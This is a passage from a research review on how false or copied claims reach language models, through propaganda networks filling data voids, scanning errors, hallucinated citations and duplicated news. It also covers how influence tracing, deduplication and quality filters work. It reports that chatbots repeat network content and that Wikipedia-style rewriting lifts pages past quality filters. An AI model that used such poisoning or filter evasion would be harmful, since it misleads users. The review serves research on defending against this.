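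Both sides agree on where chatbots fail and disagree about whether anyone is exploiting these gaps on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues think a network trying to do so would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one translates almost everything it can find. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without aiming at them. Its intentions matter for assigning blame, but they don't change the problem for a chatbot that finds only its pages.

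Blocking the network's sites doesn't remove the claims. Sadeghi reports that by May some chatbots had stopped citing those sites but repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites. One would expect this if the network mostly copies its material, since the originals and many other copies remain online. NewsGuard sells a service that helps AI companies detect such claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

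Data voids are more common in smaller languages because coverage is thinner. Sadeghi describes tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite the network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their 5 percent figure may be too low for people who use other languages.

Neither study can show whether the network has also influenced models through training, which is what many people mean by grooming. A link in an answer shows that a search found a page, but doesn't show what the model learned earlier. All ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit, including the two that don't cite sources, repeated some false claims, but leading questions can produce such answers without the network's influence. To separate the effects of search and training, researchers would have to ask neutral questions with web search turned off and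 compare the answers with those of a model trained before the articles appeared.

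## Do errors made by models come back as new sources?

People made up bixonimania and the hot dog contest, but language models also make mistakes, and some of these end up in published papers. Other authors can then cite those papers, databases can index them, and a later model can pick up the mistakes in training or through a search. The evidence for most of these steps is fairly good, but there is only weak evidence that later models pick up the mistakes in training.

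### A phrase from a bad scan

Nearly two dozen papers contain the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" or a variant of it, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about retracted research. The phrase is nonsense, though it resembles "scanning electron microscopy", a common laboratory technique. A Russian chemist noticed it in 2022, and Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found more examples through Google Scholar.

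The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has two probable origins. One is a scanning error. Magazinov pointed to a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page would join them. The other is a translation error. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri note in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025) that the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by one dot. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, and most of the papers that Magazinov found also had authors from Iran. The translation error therefore explains well how the phrase got into papers, though a model could have learned it from the badly scanned article.

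Springer Nature retracted one of the papers in 2024, citing several problems. Elsevier at first defended another paper, about cellulose made by bacteria, because its editor took the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers then compared what is publicly known about the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, the web archive that Osmanovic Thunström had in mind when planning the bixonimania hoax.

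The completions are good evidence that GPT-3 had learned the phrase, since a model that hadn't would be unlikely to produce nonsense instead of the name of a real technique. But a model that continues a snippet may only be reproducing a page it has memorized, and might never use the phrase when asked to describe a microscope.

The case for Common Crawl is weaker. Snoswell and colleagues don't report searching the archive for the phrase. GPT-3 also has more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and larger models memorize more, so the phrase could have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 memorizing it.

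It is also unclear whether a model put the phrase into any of the papers. The 2017 and 2019 papers are older than GPT-3. In the later ones, the phrase could have come from a chatbot, the same mistranslation or copying. Magazinov suspected that a model produced the phrase and a network of fraudsters plagiarized the machine-written text.

### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are easier to trace than odd phrases because anyone can check whether a paper exists, and authors have sometimes confirmed where a false reference came from. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who built a tool that flags phrases like "vegetative electron microscopy", learned in early 2026 that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature* and included an identifier that didn't lead to the preprint. One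 of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, that this was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion". In another case, a hospital librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in an article about bowel surgery didn't exist. Its author told Retraction Watch that she had used AI among other tools while drafting, and that the false references had appeared as she refined the text.

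*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common such references are by examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Zhao and colleagues first searched for each title in two large databases, allowing for small differences in spelling. A language model then removed references to things like news articles, and extracted the title again where software had misread it. This left 1.54 percent of references without a match, and the researchers looked these up in Google Scholar.

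A real reference could still have no match, because some papers are missing from databases and authors made mistakes in their references long before chatbots. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate of unmatched references just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline and attributed only the increase since then to models. Suppose 0.2 percent of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.5 percent have none now. The extra 0.3 percentage points would amount to 3,000 invented references in a month with a million references. The method estimates the total number of invented references but doesn't show which ones are invented.

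| Collection | Main subjects | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39 percent | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21 percent | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91 percent | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology | 0.27 percent | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for all of 2025, but that number is less exact than it looks. Their monthly estimates stop in August, and they used an exponential curve to project the rest of the year. If the numbers kept growing as the curve assumes, more than a third of the total is a forecast.

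Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also inflate the estimate. To check for this, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share that didn't exist was broadly what the method predicted.

Most of the increase came from papers in which only a few references had no match, rather than from a small number of entirely fake papers. Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and were also higher in papers by small teams and papers whose abstracts looked machine-written. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had invented references had published 62 percent less before 2023 than senior authors on similar papers without them. These patterns suggest that models are a major cause, but don't prove it.

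Checks by moderators and journals caught relatively few of the invented references. Moderators at arXiv rejected papers with invented references more often than other papers, but about 79 percent of these references still got through. When bioRxiv preprints later appeared in journals, 85 percent of the invented references remained. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had fewer invented references and the least influential tenth had more, with no clear trend in between.

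The real researchers named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 69 percent more publications than those named in comparable real references. Readers are probably less likely to check a reference when they recognize a name in it.

### Why another audit found so few

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, an audit published in *The Lancet*, checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found only 4,046 fabricated ones, in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number as 4,406, a slip much like the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury counted.)

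For the same archive, Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many fabricated references, 8,140, in a single month. A monthly figure for Topaz and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. They found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, and their audit covered about 66,000 papers a month on average, which gives roughly 340 fabricated references a month. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is more than twenty times as high.

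The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the PubMed database gives to each paper it lists. This excluded 23 percent of the references, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports. For the rest, they looked up each number and compared the paper it belonged to with the reference. A paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried a real paper's number. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article argued that publishers or PubMed Central add most of these numbers automatically. If so, the audit mainly caught invented references that resembled a real paper closely enough for the matching software to give them that paper's number.

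The two teams also counted differently. Topaz and colleagues tried to confirm each case, using a language model to screen out formatting errors and then searching four databases. Human reviewers agreed with the result for 91 percent of a sample, but nobody estimated how many fabricated references the audit missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may also include real papers whose titles a model had garbled, as happened to Cabanac. Topaz and colleagues would probably have classified some of those as ordinary errors.

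A third count suggests that the Lancet figure is much too low. Naddaf and Quill report an analysis by *Nature* and the company Grounded AI, which used software to screen about 4,000 publications from 2025. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 had at least one reference that seemed not to exist. Those 65 are 1.6 percent of all the publications screened, about seven times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. The two analyses covered different mixes of publications, but the 1.6 percent may itself be too low, because the journalists did not check the other 3,900. The Lancet figure of 4,046 is best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the true scale.

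Even by the higher estimate, only about one reference in 370 in PubMed Central is invented, while about one quotation in six in medicine misreports its source. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, told Retraction Watch that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. Nobody can yet detect such citations reliably on a large scale.

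Topaz and colleagues found invented references more often in review articles, where they could do the most harm. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 16.7 of every 10,000 review articles contained at least one, compared with 10.6 of every 10,000 other papers. Many authors look for references in reviews, and reviews produced most of the amplification in the beta amyloid literature. By the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the papers with invented references.

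### How an invented paper collects citations

When Google Scholar indexes a paper, it tries to link each reference to a document it already has. If it finds none, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labeled "[CITATION]" before the title. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that these entries can be legitimate, since the missing document may be a printed book or a paper that Google can't reach. But an invented paper gets the same kind of entry, with a count of the papers that cite it. Two other large databases, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, don't appear to create entries this way.

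Tay describes an invented reference that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its listed authors, Williamson and Piattoeva, are real researchers who have written about related subjects but never wrote this paper. Someone who finds the entry sees familiar names and a plausible title alongside the citations.

A chatbot may not have invented this reference, since some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An author could have merged two real papers into one citation by mistake, and others could have copied it, as in Simkin and Roychowdhury's copying model. Tay cautions that the citing papers are so poor that even their dates may be wrong.

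The 43 citations may not all have come from copying. Models often invent references by combining real authors with likely titles, so a chatbot could have given several researchers nearly the same fake reference. Google Scholar might then have grouped the variants under one entry. Copying between papers is well documented for misprints and distorted quotations, and it probably happened here too, but nobody has traced who copied from whom.

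The step from paper to database is better documented. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a Google Scholar entry for a paper supposedly presented at a 2024 computational linguistics conference. The conference had no such paper by the listed authors, and no paper with a similar title turned up anywhere. Zhao and colleagues found that entries based only on citations have become much more common since 2024 in all four collections. Some of these will be real works that Google hasn't indexed, but that alone wouldn't explain such a steep rise.

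Such entries also make invented references harder to detect. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues count a reference as real if Google Scholar has a citation entry for it with at least three citations. This keeps obscure but genuine works from being counted as invented, but the paper that Williamson and Piattoeva never wrote would also have counted as real. Zhao and colleagues' estimate therefore misses the invented references that other authors have copied most.

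### The same circle on Wikipedia

Tay compares this process to "citogenesis", a joke from the web comic *XKCD* about Wikipedia. An editor adds a false statement to a Wikipedia article without a source. A journalist reads the article and repeats the statement in a newspaper. Another editor then cites the newspaper article as the source. A reader now sees an encyclopedia and a newspaper that agree, although both got the statement from the first editor.

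Unlike an invented reference, the newspaper article exists and contains the claim Wikipedia cites it for, so a reader could check the citation and still believe the claim. The now-retracted *Cureus* paper about bixonimania would have passed a similar check, because the preprints it cited existed, though the disease was made up.

Dates can expose this circular sourcing. Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of each article, so a reader can see that the statement appeared there before the newspaper printed it. Google Scholar entries have no such public history, so Tay had to work from the dates of the citing papers.

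### From papers back into a model

An invented reference can reach a model through search. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the Williamson and Piattoeva paper. It answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. A paid version that reasoned for longer sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as false, but its answers varied with the prompt. The test shows that a chatbot can mistake a citation of a paper for proof that the paper exists. It doesn't show that an error made by one model came back through another, because a person may have invented this reference.

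The claim that models' errors return through training is still an inference. Zhao and colleagues write that tomorrow's models "will learn today's hallucinations", because developers often train on the open-access papers that the team examined. *GhostCite* (2026) says only that future models may reproduce invented citations. Neither study tested whether a later model had learned an invented citation.

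One well-established part of this route is that an error in the digitized literature can get into a model's weights. GPT-3 evidently learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from a page that software had misread.

The main doubt is whether invented references appear often enough to influence what a model generates. Tay thinks they are far too rare in training data. That is probably right for a reference that occurs in one paper, since models in the Hubble experiments learned so little from a single copy. It is less certain for a reference with 43 citations. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1's recall of real papers was already improving at a few dozen citations, although a model can also learn about a real paper from its text and from web pages about it.

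A new model could repeat an old invented reference without having learned it, by putting the same names and a similar title together again. To show that learning was involved, researchers would need to find that models trained after the reference appeared produce it more often than comparable models trained before.

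## How far does the comparison with citation chains hold, and how can it be tested?

Greenberg could follow the beta amyloid claim from paper to paper because each paper listed its sources. A model's weights contain no such list, so the distortions found in citation networks may or may not have counterparts in a model. Whether a distortion has a counterpart often depends on whether the model learned the claim in training or read it in search results.

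| Distortion | In training | In search results |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Plausible, through the mix of documents in the corpus | Plausible, through the ranking of pages |
| Amplification | Measured for copies | Measured |
| Transmutation | Measured for denials, plausible for hedges | Measured in summaries |
| Dead ends | No real counterpart | Seen in single cases |

### Matching the four distortions

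Citation bias affects training only indirectly. An author who cites four papers supporting a claim and skips six others is selecting papers by their bearing on that claim. Developers filter a training corpus by language, quality and duplication, so the six neglected papers may well get in. But the corpus will also contain many of the later papers that repeated the claim, and the model learns from each of them. The bias of earlier authors therefore affects the model through the number of sources that repeat the claim. When a model uses search, the ranking of results determines which sources it receives.

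Amplification has the closest counterpart. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9 percent of them. That figure is a minimum, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the archive. In a check of 150 matched pairs, 123 shared a source, usually a news agency, an owner or a syndication service.

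Metales and colleagues then gave older models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a larger model, the figures were 21 and 90 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93 percent after a single report. A note saying that the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 percent of the false claims after a single report without the note, but with the note it rejected every claim, including true ones. It evidently responded to the note as a warning rather than counting the three copies as one source.

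The way software divides a text can change its influence. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) put the same 160 words of evidence into a prompt as either one record or four. In four small open models, splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported, relative to the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points.

Transmutation is well documented when a model summarizes a text in its prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than earlier ones. There is also evidence from training, though it concerns denials rather than hedges. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 meters gold in 2024, and the models came to believe it. According to the news article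 *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, belief across six claims still averaged 39.9 percent when the documents also gave the correct answer.

A model that ignores "this is false" might also ignore "may", but a hedge inside a sentence could work differently from a warning around it. The type of warning also seems to matter. In an informal experiment by the LessWrong user gabeorosan, fine-tuned models mostly ignored a plain denial, but attributing the document to a known fiction author or adding a denial by a credible expert significantly lowered belief.

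Dead ends have no real counterpart in training, because a model that answers from its weights cites nothing. A chatbot with search can produce them, as ChatGPT did with the invented Williamson and Piattoeva paper. In training, documents that don't contain a claim can help a model learn it, as pages that mentioned both *La Promesse* and France apparently did for GPT-J.

### Where the comparison breaks down

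A citation leaves a visible link, which researchers can describe precisely. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (Shotton, 2010) defined 23 machine-readable relationships between papers, such as "supports", "refutes" and "qualifies". *Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) proposed a format that links each claim to the data and methods behind it, so that software could trace the claim back to them. Both systems depend on authors naming their sources, which most people who copy text on the web don't do.

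Software can recover some of the missing links. The method that Metales and colleagues used to find near-copies detected 92 percent of lightly edited reprints, but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which checked whether the later article contained new names and numbers, detected 91 percent of the reworded articles, but only 17 percent of real news articles that shared a source, because journalists who rewrite a press release usually add details of their own.

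No method can recover every link from text alone. Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that a method could do so only if texts that look the same always had the same pattern of origins. For example, two short reports of a football score might come from two reporters at the match, or from one reporter and someone who copied the score. If the wording is the same in both cases, no method can tell from the text which happened.

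Claims also spread differently in the two cases. A citation network grows as separate authors decide what to cite, and each of them could have checked the source. A language model is trained on documents that have already copied from one another, and training applies the same penalty to every document. The model is therefore more like a reader of the whole beta amyloid literature than like the network of authors who wrote it. It joins the chain only when its output becomes a source for others.

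Unlike a neurologist who doubts a citation, a model answering from its weights can't open the cited paper. A model with search can open sources, but in Shah and Ozgur's experiment GPT-4o often stopped after one false article.

What models and scientists have already read can protect them from false claims. In tests by Metales and colleagues, phi4 accepted only 24 percent of false claims that contradicted well-known facts after three copies, compared with 90 percent of claims about invented people. It was just as resistant to true news that updated an old fact, accepting 20 percent. The comparison with citation chains is therefore strongest for obscure subjects, where both models and human readers have little background knowledge.

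People also count copies of a claim as separate confirmations. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites human studies of "correlation neglect" and the "illusion of consensus", and work showing that models can recognize clues to a shared origin without using them.

### Searching the training text

When a model's training corpus is public, researchers can at least check whether a claim appears in it. Infini-gram, a search engine for very large corpora, uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that starts there. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the software can count them by finding the first and last instead of reading the whole corpus.

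Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that traces the answers of OLMo, a family of open models. It uses infini-gram to search 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) for passages that match part of an answer word for word. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

OLMoTrace can show that a sentence was in the training data, and often which website it came from. If it finds no match, the claim may still have appeared in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. For passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source. A match also doesn't show that the document caused the answer, as OLMoTrace's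 developers warn.

### Estimating which documents mattered

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead. For a training document z and an answer q, the score is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the training penalty, and ∇L is how it changes as each weight changes. The score is high when learning the document would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable. H describes the curvature of the penalty and corrects for some weights mattering more than others. H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

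In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a method called TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights and its whole corpus of 365 million passages, and compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search. For 84.5 percent of facts, at least one of BM25's top ten passages stated the fact, compared with 51.5 percent for TrackStar. But training the model for one more step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 points for TrackStar's passages and only 0.83 for BM25's. The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the answer.

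The same method gives a rough estimate of how many errors are copied. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues examined 1,592 questions the model got wrong. For 28.5 percent of them, at least one of the ten most influential passages stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor. Most of the other errors looked like guesses from partial information, such as a person's name. Some copied errors may have come from passages outside the top ten, but copying doesn't appear to explain most of this model's mistakes.

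Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose subject and answer appeared together at least ten times. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 percent. The first model therefore knew about 660 of the facts. The second lost 261 of these but gained about 160 others, partly because removing mentions of a city such as Warsaw also removed a likely wrong answer to other questions.

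A model can therefore give the right answer without training on the sentences that most obviously support it. Some supporting sentences may have passed the filter because they referred to the subject in another way, and a model can also guess from related text. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66 percent mentioned only the subject or only the answer, and 19 percent mentioned both.

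Influence estimates also get worse as more documents repeat a claim. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on made-up facts and increased the number of documents stating each fact from 1 to 50. The share of these documents identified by TRAK, a widely used method, fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. For EK-FAC, another method, the share fell from 70 to 45 percent.

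One cause is the standard penalty, −log p. Its effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, so a word the model already predicts with near certainty has little effect on them, even if that word states the fact. Removing this factor and scoring each document by its most relevant tokens raised the share identified by 35 to 72 percentage points. Without such a correction, researchers would have most trouble tracing the heavily copied claims that matter here. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of actually changing the data.

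### Changing the training text

Controlled insertion avoids these problems, because researchers choose which documents to add and can measure what changes. The Hubble models were trained this way from the start of pretraining. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used less compute in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by repeating only the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, with a small part of the text replaced. The released model, which had seen the original text in the same order, served as the control.

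In the experiment, a coin flip decided which document from each of 7,814 similar pairs to insert into the training data. After a single exposure, the log-probability of the inserted document rose on average by 0.022 per token more than that of its partner. This difference was too small to identify individual inserted documents reliably, but 13 pairs were enough to detect the average effect four times out of five. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, up to 32. About 89 percent of the average effect remained after post-training.

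Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still gained 0.042 per token, because the model had seen other papers of the same kind. Without these held-out partners for comparison, this general improvement would have looked like memory of particular papers.

Several experiments can share one training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten at once by changing 1.8 percent of the training tokens, and in a separate test they found negligible interference between the experiments. In one experiment, a program adjusted how often invented facts appeared, based on how well the model was learning them. By the end, the model answered 25 percent of questions about these facts correctly.

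### Copies and origins in one study

Researchers can use these tools to test whether a model responds to the number of copies or the number of independent origins. Some studies have already separated the two outside training. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) used a simulation with 16 reports to compare a method that treated every report as independent with one that was given their origins. When all 16 reports shared an origin, the first method's stated range contained the true value only 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the second. The gap disappeared when every report had its own origin.

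*GraphEcho* (2026) defines two measures for models that read evidence in a prompt. The first is how much the model's confidence changes when a single source reaches it by five paths instead of one. The second is how much it changes when five paths lead to five sources instead of one. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compares exact copies, paraphrases and documents from different genres. According to Liu, Zhou and Wang's summary, copies and paraphrases made answers only slightly more accurate, while varied documents helped a lot.

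A study of training could start with claims whose citation networks researchers have already mapped, such as those about beta amyloid and irrigation. Suppose a search of OLMo's corpus finds 2,000 passages that mention both beta amyloid and the muscle disease. Two people classify a random 200 of them, using categories like Shotton's. If 120 assert the claim, the corpus contains about 1,200 assertions, give or take 140. Denials are rarer, so the researchers search for them separately and find 50. Greenberg has already traced the evidence for the claim to one laboratory and the evidence against it to three.

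If the model follows frequency, it should give the claim a probability of 1,200/1,250, or 96 percent. If it instead weighs origins, starts from even odds, and treats each laboratory's result as four times as likely if that laboratory is right, the odds for the claim are 4/4³, or 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 percent. The researchers would compare these predictions with all three measures of the model's confidence.

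Real claims differ in many other ways, though, and few have had their citation networks mapped. With seven claims, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. A test would need about 29 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Even with that many claims, a correlation would not show what caused the model's confidence.

An insertion experiment could show the cause. Researchers would invent 400 subjects, such as diseases or companies, and give each one two rival answers to the same question. A coin flip would decide which answer is X and which is Y. Every subject would get 16 documents stating Y, drawn from two origins. The researchers would vary the numbers of documents and origins for X across four groups of 100 subjects.

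| Documents stating X | Origins of X | Probability of X if frequency decides | Probability of X if origins decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| 16 | 4 | 50 percent | 94 percent |
| 48 | 1 | 75 percent | 20 percent |
| 48 | 4 | 75 percent | 94 percent |

The last column again assumes that each origin changes the odds by a factor of four. If Y has two origins, the odds in favor of X are 1 to 4 when X has one origin and 16 to 1 when X has four.

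Slocum and colleagues and *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* both found that varied text teaches a model more effectively than repeated text. If the documents from four origins were also more varied, a stronger effect could come from the variety alone. Every document should therefore have its own wording, outlet and named people. The people quoted rely on a single press release in the one-origin groups and on four separate investigations in the four-origin groups.

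Rewording also avoids a problem with repeating the same text. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that such repetition helped up to about 20 exposures and then made results worse, at least with small training batches.

The experiment needs 19,200 documents. At 500 tokens each, that is 9.6 million tokens, or 0.02 percent of a 50-billion-token training stage. Banaei and colleagues replaced seven times as much. If the probability of X varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 35 points, comparing the 200 subjects that have 16 documents for X with the 200 that have 48 gives a standard error of 35 × √(2/200), or 3.5 points. The study would detect a true difference of about 10 points four times out of five. The predicted difference in the table is 25 points if the probability depends on frequency, and 74 points between one and four origins if it depends on the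 number of origins.

For another group of subjects, all the documents should state the same answer. If the model doesn't learn to prefer that answer, the training was too weak and the other results mean little.

The comparison with amplification would gain strong support if the probability of X rose with the number of copies and hardly changed with the number of independent origins. It would fail, at least for training, if the probability depended on the number of origins and not on the number of copies. A mixed result is also possible and might depend on model size, since a model with 1 billion weights may be too small to work out from the text who relied on whom. If only larger models gave more weight to independent origins, that would suggest the comparison holds less well as models improve.

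A test of the search route could use the same subjects and place a quarter as many documents in a current model's prompt. If copies raised confidence in training but not in the prompt, that would mean the model can recognize that documents share an origin when they appear together, but did not use that ability while learning.

The researchers could test transmutation with a further 100 subjects. Every document about these subjects would say only that a claim "may" be true. The researchers would ask the model about them before and after post-training. If the model mostly stated the claims as fact before post-training, it would have lost the hedge while learning from the documents. If it did so only afterward, post-training would be the more likely cause.

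## What reduces the influence of a few wrong sources?

Developers can reduce the number of copies a model learns from without knowing exactly how it weighs them. They can also filter a corpus, label its sources and change what a chatbot does with search results. Journals and authors can correct the published record. Most of these remedies catch only some wrong sources, and several also remove true claims.

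### Removing duplicates

Software that removes duplicates compares the wording of documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the process for one recent model. The software first deletes exact copies, then breaks each remaining document into short overlapping runs of tokens. Two documents that share many of these runs are probably versions of the same text. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of runs that both documents contain divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so a method called MinHash reduces each document to a short signature, and the software examines only pairs with similar signatures. Finally, it counts the tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. If the count is low enough, it keeps only the document with the higher priority. Beam's developers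 accept that this sometimes deletes a document that isn't a copy.

*Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues in which removing exact repeats cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold. However, this result concerns reciting a text rather than adopting a claim.

Filters that look for shared wording miss paraphrases because they have little wording in common with the original. In the tests by Metales and colleagues, lightly edited reprints had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.81 with the original article, well above the cutoff of 0.6. Articles that the model phi4 had reworded scored 0.04. Lowering the cutoff doesn't solve this, because a cutoff low enough to flag 5 percent of the other articles used for comparison still caught only 6 percent of the rewrites.

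Removing duplicate documents also leaves many near-copies of passages, which add to memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, trained four small models on made-up passages and altered copies of them. A copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced added 60 to 65 percent as much to memorization as an exact copy, and a copy with half replaced added 13 to 19 percent as much. They also searched SlimPajama, a public corpus whose developers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies there had, on average, about 3,000 more copies with around a tenth of the text changed.

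Shilov and colleagues found that memorization depended much more on shared words than on shared meaning. But they measured memory of a particular passage. A model can still learn a fact from varied wording, as the reworded biographies in the Hubble experiments show. Larger models may treat paraphrases more like copies. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi et al., 2026) compared how training on a text and on its translation would change a model's weights. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than changes from unrelated texts, but they became more similar as models improved.

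Removing duplicates from the training data can make a model less likely or more likely to repeat a false claim. If 50 sites reprint a false press release and ten reporters write their own accurate articles, a model that matches the proportions in its training data gives the false claim a probability of 50/60, or 83 percent. Keeping one copy of the press release lowers this to 1/11, or 9 percent. But if five differently worded pages give a wrong answer and 500 pages give the right one, and removing duplicates cuts those 500 to 50, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 1 percent to 9 percent.

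### Quality filters

Developers also discard pages that seem low-quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the common method. Developers train a small classifier to distinguish texts they consider good from ordinary web pages, use it to score every page, and keep the highest-scoring fraction. The score measures how closely a page resembles the chosen texts, and no step checks whether the page is true.

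Changing a page's style can therefore get it past a filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information unchanged. All three filters they tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average, and about 5 to 7 percent of pages went from failing to passing, depending on the filter. The model may have changed some of the content despite its instructions, and the study didn't test false pages separately. Still, a false claim written in Wikipedia's style should get the same advantage.

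These filters also score some subjects, such as science, higher than others. They are therefore more likely to remove a true page on a low-scoring subject than a false page on a high-scoring one.

### Training with source labels

A model might learn to discount poor sources if each training text were labeled with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's web address in front of its text for the first 90 percent of training, then left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights matched the average test performance of ordinary training while using 33 percent less data. Further tests, some with scrambled addresses, suggested that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a 40 percent saving in data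 from web addresses, but no noticeable gain in training speed from labels for quality or topic.

These savings in training data don't show that the model became harder to mislead. Evidence on that comes from smaller experiments. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources, along with unlabeled descriptions that mostly agreed with one of them. The models learned to follow that source. This fits what Krasheninnikov and colleagues found with meaningless tags. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe existing models trained with source labels as small proofs of concept that lack modern post-training.

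A web address identifies the publisher of a claim, which may not be its origin. If ten sites reprinted one press release, the copies would have ten different labels. The label would have to name the press release to help with copied claims.

### Does machine rewriting multiply rare claims?

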